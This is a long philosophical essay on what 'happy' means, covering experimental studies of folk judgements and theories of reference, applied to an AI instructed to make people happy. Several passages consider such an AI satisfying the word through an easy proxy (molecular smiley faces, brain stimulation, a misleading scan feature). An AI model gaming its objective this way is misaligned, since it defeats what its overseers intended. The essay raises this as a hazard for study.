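The results support a slightly weaker claim, because satisfaction may also affect how happy people judge someone to be. In the first study, readers rated John as happier when he felt good and was satisfied than when he only felt good. When the researchers changed the story from physics to a marriage, the husband who felt good but was dissatisfied scored only 4.44, not far above "in between". However, the researchers suggest that mixed information of any kind might pull ratings towards the middle.

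In the first study, 17.6% of those who read the conflicting stories answered on the side of the midpoint that life satisfaction views predict. Only 9 of 81 readers denied that John was happy when he felt good but was dissatisfied, whereas 19 of 78 called him happy when he felt bad but was satisfied. Some people seem to accept satisfaction as enough for happiness without thinking that happiness requires it.

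The researchers also asked readers whether John was satisfied with his life, which they had read in the story. About 32% of those who read that he felt good but was dissatisfied answered that he was satisfied, and about 29% of those who read that he was satisfied answered that he was not. Far fewer were wrong about how he felt. In the second study, readers rated the satisfied John's satisfaction at 4.26 and the dissatisfied John's at 3.86, although the ratings should have been near opposite ends of the scale.

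Asking about satisfaction first, before anyone had mentioned happiness, did not significantly change the number of mistakes readers made. It should have reduced them if readers first decided that John was happy and then assumed that a happy man must be satisfied. Reuter and his colleagues therefore think that people assume someone is satisfied directly from hearing that he feels good.

This weakens the test of life satisfaction views, because readers who misread John's satisfaction weren't considering the case the researchers had in mind. But the main result held among readers who got the facts right. The mistakes would also affect an AI that learned what "satisfied" means from human labels, since many of those labels would actually describe how people felt.

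### Happiness that depends on a deception

Reuter's studies don't show which kind of affect matters. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron summarises informal surveys of his own, in which a bare majority of good feelings over bad was not enough for people to call someone happy. He mentions elsewhere that people may call someone unhappy who tends to break down in tears in quiet moments, even if that person mostly feels good and is satisfied with life. Both results fit the emotional state view better than hedonism. But Haybron invented that view, and he describes the methods of these early surveys as primitive.

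Haybron and Markus Kneer later ran more careful studies of whether circumstances matter as well as feelings. In two of them, which Bronsteen and colleagues describe, readers rated a man who is cheerful and satisfied with his life, then rated him again after learning that his family and friends secretly despise him. The case resembles Nozick's example of the deceived artist. In two other studies, Kneer and Haybron combined good and bad feelings with good and bad circumstances.

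Kneer and Haybron (2024) report in *Happiness and well-being* that feelings mattered far more than circumstances for every expression they tested. About two-thirds of participants ignored circumstances entirely when deciding whether someone was "happy". Circumstances made substantially more difference to whether participants said the person was "doing well" or had a "good life" or an "enviable life".

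So most people would probably call the woman in the tank happy, as long as they accepted that she really had the feelings the machine gave her. Many of them could also say, without contradicting themselves, that she isn't living a good life. The remaining third are harder to interpret, because they may think that happiness requires true beliefs, or they may have imagined that a man whose family despises him would sense that something was wrong.

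Feelings also seem to dominate when people judge well-being. Bronsteen and colleagues described a gifted painter called Richard, varying how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter and how much recognition he received. They then asked how well his life had gone for him. All three affected the answers, but Richard's feelings had an especially strong effect. "Happy" and the well-being terms therefore differ in degree, at least for the average reader.

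### Whether wicked people can be happy

If happiness is purely a state of mind, a cruel person can be as happy as a kind one. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert says it makes sense to call a man happy after a day spent killing his parents. The philosopher Philippa Foot denied that a Nazi commandant who loved his work in a death camp could be happy.

The experimental dispute began when two early studies seemed to conflict. Joshua Knobe (2009) puzzled over both in *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*. In Haybron's study, people said that a deluded man was happy but lacked well-being. Sven Nyholm's study described two doctors, one working in a field hospital in Africa and the other in a Nazi death camp. Both often found their work upsetting but felt deeply fulfilled by contributing to an important cause. People said that the first doctor was happy and the second wasn't.

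A commenter on Knobe's post suggested two explanations for this. Moral judgement might be part of what "happy" means, or people might use it as evidence of how someone feels, because they expect doing wrong to feel bad. Nyholm answered with another of his studies, about a gay man. Participants who thought the man's life was immoral tended not to call him happy, even though the story involved no killing that would make his good feelings hard to believe. But the characters in both of Nyholm's stories had mixed feelings, so readers could still imagine for themselves how much the bad ones mattered.

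In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues tried to leave readers no room to doubt how the characters felt. Their characters feel good nearly every day, rarely feel bad and are highly satisfied with their lives. For example, a nurse called Sarah either gives sick children vitamins or poisons them, and feels wonderful in both versions. On a 7-point scale, people who read about a good character agreed more strongly that the character was happy (6.34) than people who read about a bad one (5.44). The difference persisted when the same people read both versions, and experts on happiness showed it as much as anyone else.

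In another study, the researchers asked some people whether the character was happy and others whether the character "feels good". The bad characters scored lower on happiness (5.87 against 6.59) but almost the same on feeling good (6.57 against 6.60). This suggests that readers accepted the story's description of the characters' feelings but still considered the bad characters less happy.

The most informative study compared moral differences with differences in wealth, jobs and surroundings. Some readers learned how the characters felt, and others had to work it out from the rest of the story. The table gives the average happiness ratings.

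| What differed between the characters | Feelings not stated: good life / bad life | Feelings stated to be good: good life / bad life |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, job or surroundings | 5.76 / 2.57 | 6.49 / 6.20 |
| Moral conduct | 4.65 / 2.20 | 6.29 / 4.93 |

When the story didn't mention feelings, readers thought that poor people and people with terrible jobs were much less happy than others. Once readers knew that these people felt good, most of the difference disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant. Readers had used poverty and bad jobs as evidence about feelings, and stopped doing so when they were told about the feelings directly. The difference based on morality shrank too, but more than half of it remained. Phillips and colleagues infer that morality is part of the concept of happiness and not just evidence about feelings.

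They suggest that "happy" might be a dual character concept, like "scientist". A physics professor who runs experiments but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but people will say that in a deeper sense she isn't a scientist. Similarly, a contented poisoner might be happy in one sense but not truly happy.

They also tested whether readers were reluctant to say anything nice about someone they disliked. If so, the worst people should have received the lowest happiness ratings. But readers rated a white supremacist terrorist as slightly happier than a shallow liar who uses people to get ahead (5.74 against 5.23). This counts against the dislike explanation, but it doesn't obviously favour a moral concept of happiness, since readers may have supposed that the terrorist had a sense of purpose and no regrets.

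### Kneer and Haybron's reply

In their draft reply, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) first point out that readers still rated the poisoner and the other bad characters well above the middle of the scale. These readers thought wicked people were only a little less happy, so they clearly disagreed with Aristotle, who thought a wicked person can't be happy at all.

Average ratings can also differ when most people see no difference. Kneer and Haybron reanalyzed Phillips's data from people who had read both versions of a story, and found that 67% had given the good and bad characters exactly the same happiness rating. The share was about 80% for the nurse, but 50% for an uncle who rapes his niece and about 60% for a school janitor who steals from students to buy alcohol.

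Stealing from lockers seemed to detract more from happiness than murdering children did, which would be strange if true. Readers' written explanations suggest why. Several said that the janitor was an alcoholic and so couldn't really be happy, and others said that the uncle was sick or deceiving himself. Phillips and colleagues sorted the explanations themselves. In about 48% of them, readers said that the characters were in different states of mind, and in only about 22% did they say that morality was directly relevant to happiness.

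Kneer and Haybron then wrote stories about wrongdoing that wouldn't suggest a disturbed mind. They compared a slave owner in the American South in the early 1800s with a kind doctor of the same period, and a warrior who tortures captives with a merciful trader. The slave owner's neighbours accept what he does, and he is cheerful, untroubled and sleeps well. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. When asked directly, about four in five also said that "happy" doesn't imply being a good person.

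They write that the link between happiness and morality "essentially vanished" in these stories, but participants still rated the good characters significantly happier on average. The difference fell only from .55 standard deviations in Phillips's study to .35. However, this remaining difference came from about a fifth of the participants.

Phillips's readers rated the good and bad characters as feeling equally good, which is the result that should trouble Kneer and Haybron most. Kneer and Haybron could answer that the bad characters feel good on the surface but are disturbed underneath, and that people count this as unhappiness. The case of the cheerful person who breaks down in tears supports this answer. But the answer needs something like the emotional state view, because a strict hedonist can count hidden distress only if it makes the person's experience less pleasant.

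*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2024) gives the best evidence that readers distinguish happiness from being good. Kneer and Haybron asked 283 people about the slave owner, the warrior and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Roughly three-quarters thought the bad characters were as happy as the good ones and doing just as well, but only about a third thought their lives were equally good. People evidently disapproved of the slave owner and were able to say so, but most didn't do it by denying that he was happy.

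Most English speakers probably use "happy" for a state of mind and treat wrongdoing only as evidence about that state, while perhaps a fifth to a quarter either give the word a moral meaning or can't believe in a contented slave owner. An AI told to give people good lives would therefore have to consider how those people treat others, whereas an AI told to make them happy would not, if it followed majority usage.

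### What the stories leave out

In almost all of these experiments, readers learn from the story how the person feels. John "felt good almost every single day", and Sarah rarely feels sad or lonely. Real observers can't be that certain of another person's feelings. The results therefore support feeling as the main criterion for happiness, but they don't show which sign people would trust when they aren't told how someone feels.

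In one study, Phillips and colleagues told readers about a character's life and feelings and asked them to choose the matching face from a series that ran from very negative to very positive. This is the reverse of the AI's task, which is to infer a feeling from a face. In the study with the table above, half of the readers weren't told how the characters felt. They had only the characters' morals or circumstances to go on, and no smile, survey answer or brain scan.

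The philosophers Stephanie Hare and Nicole Vincent imagined a case closer to the AI's problem, discussed in an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In it, scientists have built a "cerebroscope", a device that shows what is happening in a person's brain. Hare and Vincent ask whether the person or the scientists would know best what makes that person happy. Argyle would presumably have sided with the person. Nobody in the experiments above asked ordinary people this question.

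### A study that would test the signs

A researcher could adapt Phillips's comparison of stated and unstated feelings by telling participants about a woman named Anna. Participants would see a photograph of her smiling or not smiling, read that she had told a friend she was or wasn't happy, and see a brain reading that did or didn't show activity linked to pleasure. Combining these signs gives eight versions.

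A third of participants would learn nothing else. Another third would also read that Anna feels good, and the rest would read that she feels bad. The resulting 24 versions, with 50 people per version, would require 1,200 participants, about three times as many as Reuter's second study. Everyone would rate both how happy Anna is and how good she feels, and could answer "can't tell" to either question.

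Ratings from participants who knew only the signs would show how much weight people give to each sign. Answers from participants who also knew how Anna feels would show whether people treat a sign only as evidence of her feelings. If they do, its effect should mostly disappear once they know how she feels, as the effect of poverty did. If people who know that Anna feels good still call her less happy because she said she wasn't happy, they may think that being willing to say you are happy is part of being happy.

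They may instead doubt that she really feels good, as many readers doubted that the uncle was contented, so the researcher has to ask how good she feels as well as how happy she is. Few people know what a brain reading means, so the researcher would also have to tell them how often such readings had matched people's reports in the past, and vary this figure to see how much the answers depend on it.

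In a second round, researchers would tell participants that a device had produced one of the signs, for example by holding Anna's mouth in a smile or sending current into her brain. People would presumably stop trusting the smile. Their answers about the current are much harder to predict, because it might have produced the feeling as well as the brain reading.

The researcher should also recruit people who don't speak English. Reuter and his colleagues kept only native English speakers in their first study, and Kneer and Haybron did the same for the stories about the slave owner. Phillips recruited Americans online and researchers through academic mailing lists. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages may have no equivalent of "good life". Sotgiu (2016) notes in *Conceptions of Happiness and Unhappiness among Italian Psychology Undergraduates* that the meaning of happiness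 varies somewhat between languages, cultures and individuals.

Cultures can differ in their beliefs about happiness and still mean the same thing by the word. *Emotion beliefs*, a 2024 review, reports that people in many non-Western cultures commonly believe that happiness leads to bad outcomes. Someone who expects a disaster to follow a cheerful week can still agree with an American about who was cheerful. But if Polish and English readers gave different answers about the same Anna, an AI would need to know which language its instructions were in.

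## Whether the meaning of the word settles the new cases

Surveys show how people use "happy" when a story tells them how somebody feels. Hardly anyone has considered whether to call a man happy if he lies still while an electrode stimulates the pleasure regions of his brain. But a word can apply to things its users have never thought about. For example, the definition of "prime number" determines whether a number is prime even if nobody has ever considered that number.

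"Happy" has no definition of that sort. If the word already applies to the man with the electrode, or already fails to, something other than a definition must make it so. Some philosophers have proposed the hidden nature of the state people have been talking about all along, or the fact that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others. Others think usage leaves some cases open until someone decides them, or that a word can have several equally good extensions at once.

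### A hidden nature behind the signs

Hilary Putnam's *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970) argues that scientists can discover what some words apply to. Someone who calls a liquid an acid suggests that it would taste sour in water and that the sourness comes from an "essential nature" the liquid shares with other acids, even if she doesn't know what that nature is. Chemists now say that acids donate protons. They learned this by developing theories, and couldn't have learned it just by thinking about the word "acid".

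Putnam's most famous example is Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and behaves like H₂O in ordinary conditions. Putnam (1973) imagined visitors from Earth who assume that "water" means the same on both planets until they find out about XYZ. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, held that the word applied to different liquids on the two planets even in 1750, when no chemist could have told them apart. If so, there can be a definite answer to what a word applies to even when none of its users can work it out.

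The same argument for happiness would go like this:

1. People use "happy" for whatever state underlies the ordinary cases, not for the signs themselves.
2. A single state underlies the ordinary cases and normally causes the smiles and reports.
3. If people use a word for whatever state underlies certain cases, and there is a single such state, then the word applies to exactly the people who are in it, whether or not anyone can recognise them.
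4. Therefore, "happy" applies to exactly the people who are in that state.

(The second premise leaves out brain activity because this may be part of the state rather than an effect of it.)

The argument gives sensible answers in several split cases. The man with the paralysed face is happy at the concert, because he is in the state that makes other people smile. The miserable waiter isn't in that state, so he isn't happy. The man with the electrode is happy if the current puts him in that state. Settling his case requires finding out more about what the current does, rather than making a decision.

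The first premise is plausible but not obvious. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) ask how anyone can tell whether a word is supposed to name a natural kind, and whose intentions count. "Weed", for example, means a plant that somebody doesn't want where it is growing, so weeds have no hidden nature for a botanist to discover. "Happy" seems more like "acid" than like "weed", because people treat a smile as evidence and stop calling someone happy when they learn that the smile was an act. Objecting that "happy" isn't a scientific word wouldn't help much, because Putnam extended his account even to words for artifacts, such as "pencil" and "chair", as lecture notes from the University of Washington explain.

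The third premise has critics too. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth depends on the claim that kinds have essences, which the way scientists actually classify things doesn't support. If so, the argument would be doubtful even for water. But the second premise matters most for happiness, because it makes a claim about people that evidence could disprove.

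### Whether a single state causes the signs

When the child unwraps the present she hoped for, she gets something she wanted and she enjoys it. Her mood improves, and she may think her birthday is going well. Each of these could help cause her smile or her report. In ordinary life they occur together so often that nobody has to say which one "happy" names.

The separation of wanting from liking doesn't refute the second premise by itself. A prospector who finds gold mixed with quartz can still use "gold" to mean only the gold, and people who talk about happiness may always have meant liking. But the phrase "whatever normally causes the smiles and reports" fits both wanting and liking, since both are usually present when people smile. Liking is the better candidate because people don't call a compulsive gambler happy once they learn that he doesn't enjoy gambling. So the way people use the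 word determines which state it refers to, and neuroscientists can only describe that state afterwards.

Life satisfaction is harder to set aside, since the tired new parent has it without feeling good. Two states may therefore underlie the ordinary cases. Putnam allowed for this with words like "jade", which applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions. If "happy" works like "jade", the AI could meet its goal by raising either affect or life satisfaction, and would presumably raise whichever was easier.

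Putnam also allowed that the things people call by one name may have so many different structures that their hidden nature stops mattering, and superficial characteristics then decide what the word applies to. For happiness, those characteristics are the signs, and the AI would still have three signs that disagree.

Saul Kripke, whose work on names and natural kinds resembles Putnam's, used pain to point out another difficulty. XYZ can look like water without being water, but a state that feels like pain is pain, whatever the brain is doing. The same seems true of feeling happy. Suppose the hidden nature of happiness were a certain pattern of opioid activity, and an injured woman's brain produced exactly the same feeling in another way. It would be absurd to tell her that she only seemed to feel good. If happiness has a hidden nature, it is more likely to be the feeling than the brain activity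 behind it. But an AI can't use a scanner to examine a feeling the way a chemist examines a liquid, because scientists calibrated the scans against reports and faces.

### Whether all pleasures feel alike

Even the feeling may not be a single state. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared the pleasures of drinking when very thirsty, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy, and could find no quality that they all shared. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem.

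Some philosophers reply that pleasures do share a feeling. Ben Bramble thinks this feeling runs through the whole pleasant experience, so people can't easily pick it out and attend to it. Roger Crisp compares pleasantness to colour. Red and blue share no shade, yet both are colours, and anyone who can see knows what it is to be coloured.

Others think that pleasures have in common only the person's attitude to them. On Parfit's view, an experience is a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while having it. Berridge's results, which show that people can want things without liking them, don't refute this view if we can tell two kinds of wanting apart. The wanting he measured is a pull towards a drug or a bet, and a gambler can feel that pull without wanting the experience of gambling for its own sake. Behaviour alone often won't be enough to show which kind of wanting a person has.

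Brain scans show that different pleasures activate overlapping regions, which is some evidence that they share a common process. But a common process doesn't have to produce a common feeling. The heart beats faster in both fear and exercise, for example, though the two feel different.

The dispute affects whether the woman with the thalamic electrode felt pleasure while she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator. On the view that pleasures share a feeling, she did. On Parfit's view, she did only if she still wanted the sensation for its own sake then, which her doctors' report doesn't reveal. The two views would also lead an AI to different shortcuts. The AI would need to produce the right feeling if pleasure is a feeling, but if pleasure is an attitude, it could leave people's sensations unchanged and make people want the ones they already have.

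### A cluster instead of a single state

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, offered a way to keep the idea of a hidden nature without requiring it to be a single state. He thought that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Tigers typically have stripes, four legs and sharp teeth, but no tiger needs all of these. A three-legged albino is still a tiger because it belongs to a population in which breeding and inheritance keep the properties together.

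Happiness might be a cluster like this. Someone in a good mood is more sociable, which helps her to make friends, and her friends keep her in a good mood. They also give her reasons to be satisfied with her life and to say so. On this account, the man with the paralysed face is clearly happy, because he lacks only one property from the cluster and the others still sustain each other. The man with the electrode has only one property from the cluster, and the current sustains it without the others, so he probably does not count as happy.

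Boyd accepted that some things will be borderline members of a kind because they have only some of its properties, and that no further facts will settle whether they belong. His account therefore loses part of the appeal of Putnam's. It also depends on the mechanism continuing to work. If the AI produces smiles, reports and pleasure separately for billions of people, good moods will no longer lead to friendship or satisfaction, and the word may no longer have a cluster of properties to refer to.

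### The simplest property that fits

Any account that relies on hidden states must specify which one the word names, and David Lewis gave a general answer in *New Work* (1983). He started from the fact that properties are extremely plentiful. If any collection of things counts as sharing a property, then everything shares some property with everything else. Properties, he wrote, "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*).

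The way people have used a word so far can fit several meanings that disagree about new cases. Philosophers illustrate this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Similarly, an AI might take "happy" to mean "feeling good before 2030 or smiling after that". This meaning fits everything people have said so far about who is happy, so the AI would use the word correctly until 2030 and then start calling anyone who smiles happy.

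Lewis's solution is that a word's meaning depends both on how people use it and on what there is to mean. Some properties are more natural than others, and a more natural property is a more eligible meaning. Green is more natural than grue, so "green" means green. He treats the rules of arithmetic similarly. "Quadding" gives the same answers as adding for small numbers, but gives 5 when a number is too big. A pupil who has added only small numbers has done nothing that rules out quadding, yet she means to add, because adding is going on in the same way. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", in Lewis's words, because it follows one rule for small numbers and another for big ones.

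Lewis says that naturalness has to be traded off against fit with usage, so people can still refer to grue if they go out of their way, as the previous paragraphs do. He applies the same idea to what people want. If a woman seems to want a long life, we should suppose that she does, and not that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. Likewise, we should suppose that the people who built the AI wanted happiness, and not some odd substitute that matches it until 2030.

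*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) explains how Lewis measures naturalness. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, and other properties are less natural the longer their shortest definition in terms of these. Williams suggests a toy version that counts the connectives in the definition, such as "and" and "or".

If we treat the three signs as the basic vocabulary, we can try the toy version on their eight combinations. Sixteen concepts fit both the ordinary cases and the agreed answers about the concertgoer and the waiter. The table shows four of them.

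| Concept of happiness | Connectives | Bored host | Laughing widow | Patient in low spirits | Man with the electrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports being happy | 0 | Happy | Not happy | Happy | Not happy |
| Has pleasure-related brain activity | 0 | Not happy | Happy | Not happy | Happy |
| Has both of these | 1 | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy | Not happy |
| Has at least two of the three signs | 4 | Happy | Happy | Not happy | Not happy |

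Two concepts tie for simplest, and they disagree about every remaining case. The way people use the word can break the tie, because most people would say that neither the bored host nor the patient in low spirits is happy. That leaves two candidates, brain activity by itself and report combined with brain activity. The first is simpler because its definition has one fewer "and", so by this measure the widow and the man with the electrode are both happy.

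Letting an AI act on that result would be rash. The result depends on treating "pleasure-related brain activity" as a single term, although neuroscientists use the phrase for several processes. With a separate term for each process, the definition might need several connectives, and the definition based on reports might then be the better candidate. Lewis avoids choosing a vocabulary by using that of physics, but Williams says he has no real idea how anyone would define shoes, string or sealing wax in terms of microphysics. Happiness is surely no easier to define that way. There is also no agreed way to weigh naturalness against fit, so even exact definitions wouldn't settle how many cases a simpler concept may fail to fit.

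### Natural for physics and natural for people

Lewis thinks naturalness is a fact about the world that would be the same if there were no people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes an opposing view that people who call a property natural are projecting their own concerns onto the world. Shapiro and Roberts give an everyday example of classification that depends on such concerns. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken.

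The two kinds of naturalness could make "happy" refer to different states. A scientist who wants the fewest and most general laws of pleasure might favour the brain activity that makes sugar taste good to rats and probably also to people. This would be a compact state that many animals share, and the man with the electrode could be in it. Someone deciding whether to worry about a friend wants to know whether he enjoys things, copes with setbacks and will still be all right next week. She is asking about something like Haybron's emotional condition, and a burst of pleasure from an electrode is little evidence of it.

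Human perception might pick out yet another property. People readily see faces, even in two dots and a curved line. So a property that is natural for human eyes could include Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces, although it would look like a strange mixture to a physicist or a biologist.

Yudkowsky made a related point in 2008, in reply to Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. Legg had argued that a superintelligence must be very good at forming deep abstractions, so it wouldn't confuse smiley faces with happy people by accident. Yudkowsky agreed that deep abstractions matter but said that one example can fit several. An apple, for instance, is a red thing, a product of evolution and something people buy and sell. He added that you can know a smile is unusual without knowing how to classify it, as with the smile of someone with half their face burned off.

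Lewis could reply that some of the apple's abstractions are more natural than others. Evolution explains far more about apples than redness does. But price explains better than evolution why a farmer plants one variety over another, and the farmer isn't using a shallow concept. Armstrong similarly says that historians need nationality far more than eye colour, while geneticists need eye colour far more than nationality. So Legg was probably right that a superintelligence would find the deep abstractions, and Yudkowsky was right that it would still have to choose one.

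Also, the simplest concept for an AI may not be the one people had in mind. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) mentions a medical AI that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in scans but had really learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat them. Presumably it had learned the easier pattern, like the network that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

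One response is to measure naturalness by the language of the people who give the instructions. Williams considers a version in which the most eligible properties are those with short definitions in English, which would favour "feels good" over any description in terms of neurons. But he notes that if French speakers used *vert* for a range of colours slightly bluer than those English speakers call "green", the theory would wrongly assign the French word a meaning too close to the English one. It would make the same mistake with the Polish word for "happy", even if Poles had always used it more sparingly than English speakers use theirs.

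### Cases that nobody has decided

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that most words for things in the world have gaps in their meaning. He introduced this idea in a 1945 paper and called it open texture. Shapiro and Roberts define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies.

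In his example, a man sees a cat next door, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. He might call it a cat with extraordinary powers or a new species. Nothing English speakers have said about cats settles which description is right, because they never expected to need an answer.

Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. People can make a vague word such as "tall" more precise by choosing a height. They can't close every gap in a word like "gold" this way, because they can't foresee every case that might raise a doubt. He imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. A follower of Putnam would answer that scientists can find out whether the metal is gold by investigating its structure. On Waismann's view, they might learn everything about the structure and still have to decide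 whether to call it gold.

Shapiro and Roberts point out that such gaps often appear when something speakers took for granted stops being true. They borrow an example from Simon Blackburn. People used to assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the baby, and usually brought it up. Once doctors could transfer an egg from one woman to another, it became pointless to ask which of them was the "real" mother. Speakers can respond to such a gap by deciding the case, using the word in more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

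When people call someone happy, they also assume that nobody else controls her pleasure and that, if she feels wonderful, something good has usually happened to her. The electrode makes both assumptions false, so the ordinary use of the word may well not settle whether a person stimulated by it is happy.

The other five split cases are not open in Waismann's sense, because disagreement among the signs isn't enough to make a case open. People have long known bored hosts, laughing widows and smiling servants, and the word "happy" developed among people who had to deal with them. But a powerful AI could produce combinations of signs and circumstances that nobody has met before. Each decision about one of them would leave others undecided, so the builders could not have a complete list of rulings when they switched the AI on.

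*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. In his cat example, he also asks whether the man can ever be certain that there is a cat next door. That doubt could remain even if "cat" had a perfectly sharp boundary.

The man with the electrode raises both sorts of question. An observer doesn't know whether the current feels pleasant to him, which is a question about the man. Suppose we then learn that he feels intense pleasure but has no other good feelings and no thoughts about his life. If we still hesitate to call him happy, our doubt is about the word. Much of the original puzzle comes from not knowing what he feels, and deciding what the word means wouldn't tell us that.

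### Several extensions at once

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that a word's reference can be indeterminate even in physics, and even when the people using the word don't notice. Isaac Newton and his followers used "mass" for what they took to be a single quantity, but Einstein's theory of relativity has two. A body's proper mass is the same at any speed, while its relativistic mass is its proper mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is its speed and c is the speed of light.

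Newtonians believed that mass doesn't change with speed, which is true only of proper mass, and that momentum equals mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. The two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion for an airliner, but at 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about double proper mass. No Newtonian had observed anything for which the difference mattered. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Field concluded that the Newtonians' word "mass" "partially referred" to both quantities. A Newtonian statement is true if it holds for both, false if it holds for neither, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

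People's remarks about happiness conflict in the same way. They say that happiness always feels good, which is true of affect but not of life satisfaction. They also say that you can be happy on a miserable day, which is true only if they mean life satisfaction. In most lives, affect and life satisfaction match closely enough that nobody notices these remarks can't both be true of one state. If "happy" partially refers to both states, a person who has both is definitely happy, and a person who has neither definitely isn't. The tired new parent has only one, and so is neither definitely happy nor definitely not happy.

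Lewis's theory could restore a single meaning if one candidate were more natural than the other. Williams notes that physicists now usually use "mass" for proper mass, which they find more interesting because it doesn't depend on the observer. They can therefore say that Newton was talking about proper mass all along. A similar tiebreaker is hard to find for happiness. Affect may be more useful to a neuroscientist, but an economist who wants to predict whether people will leave their jobs or marriages might learn more from life satisfaction.

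Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, explains why such indeterminacy can go unnoticed. He discusses words whose meaning comes from a set of assumptions. "Atom", for instance, might mean whatever is the smallest part of matter that chemists can separate, differs from one element to another, and combines in simple ratios. Nobody has said exactly which assumptions belong to the definition, but this usually does no harm because every reasonable choice of assumptions picks out the same thing. The definition needs tightening only when different choices pick out different things.

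The assumptions about happiness might include that happy people smile, say they are happy, feel good, enjoy what they have and are satisfied with their lives. In ordinary cases, any reasonable selection from this list identifies the same people, so it doesn't matter that the word's meaning leaves open which items are required. It does matter for an AI that can produce some of them without the others. People could tighten the definition, as Papineau recommends, but they would be changing the word's meaning rather than discovering it.

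Field's approach needs a list of acceptable extensions, and the results depend on which ones are on it. If all 64 concepts that fit the ordinary cases are acceptable, none of the split cases has a definite answer, because each counts as happy under exactly half of the concepts. If only theories of happiness with serious defenders are acceptable, many more cases have definite answers. Adding the minority view that wicked people can't be happy would mean there is no definite answer to whether any given contented slave owner is happy. Field's argument doesn't include a standard for how good an extension has to be to get onto the list.

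### What happened to "death"

"Death" is a useful precedent because, within living memory, its signs stopped always occurring together. Franklin and colleagues describe how people once identified death with the stopping of the heart, which was easy to check and always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and start it again. They say a police AI with the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The usual definition is now the death of the brain, and it might have to change again if doctors learn to rebuild brains.

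Franklin and colleagues treat this as one change, but it involved two kinds of patient, and whether people discovered or decided what death is depends on which kind we consider.

The first case is a woman whose heart stops during surgery and who goes home a week later. Hardly anyone thinks that she died and came back to life. People had always understood death to be permanent, and a stopped heart was only the best sign of it. When surgeons made that sign unreliable, people stopped relying on it but kept the same concept of death. This looks like discovery, and it supports the view that "death" named an underlying condition all along.

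A man whose brain has permanently stopped working can still have a beating heart and warm skin while a ventilator keeps him breathing. Before ventilators, nobody could stay in this condition for more than a few minutes. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors should count such patients as dead, because they placed a burden on families and hospitals and because the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. These may be good reasons to count the patients as dead, but neither is evidence about whether the word "dead" already applied to them.

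Later events also look more like people deciding what counts as death than discovering it. A model law of 1981, which most American states adopted in some form, counts a person as dead if either circulation and breathing or the whole brain has irreversibly stopped. By Lewis's standard, this definition is worse because it joins two conditions with "or". In December 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead because she had lost all brain function. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law makes an exception for patients whose religion rejects brain death, and she remained legally alive there until 2018.

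People who agree on all the biology still disagree about whether some patients on ventilators are dead, partly because some of them think of death as the end of an organism and others as the end of a person. A defender of hidden natures can say that one of the two states was wrong. Perhaps death is the end of an organism as an integrated whole, and biologists can find out whether an organism on a ventilator has ended. But learning more about the body wouldn't show whether "death" meant the end of the organism or the end of the person in 1850, when the two ended together.

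The surgical patient resembles the man with the paralysed face, because both lack a familiar sign although their underlying condition is clear. The man on the ventilator resembles the man with the electrode, because in both a machine maintains part of a state that used to occur only as a whole. Franklin and colleagues recommend extending a concept in the way that keeps as much of its meaning as possible. That is good advice for the surgical patient, but it doesn't settle whether the heartbeat or the brain is more important to the concept's meaning in the case of the man on the ventilator.

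### Where the accounts agree

For the comparison with happiness, suppose each person's general mood and view of life match the feeling in the example. The waiter is miserable at home as well as at work, and the man at the concert is cheerful and satisfied with his life.

Hidden nature, naturalness, open texture and partial indeterminacy then agree on four of the six split cases. The man with the paralysed face is happy, while the bored host, the waiter and the patient in low spirits are not. If the current makes the man with the electrode want more of it without giving him any pleasure, he isn't happy either, because he has none of the states that "happy" might name. The table shows where the accounts differ.

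| Person | Hidden nature | Naturalness | Open texture | Partial indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The widow, who enjoys the story while she grieves | Happy if the underlying state is pleasure, but not if it is a lasting mood | Happy if pleasure is the more natural state, but human interests may favour mood | Not a new case, since usage already allows for a happy moment in an unhappy year | No definite answer |
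| The man with the electrode, if the current gives him pleasure and nothing else | Happy if pleasure is the underlying state | Happy if pleasure is the more natural state, but human interests may favour mood | Open until someone decides | No definite answer |
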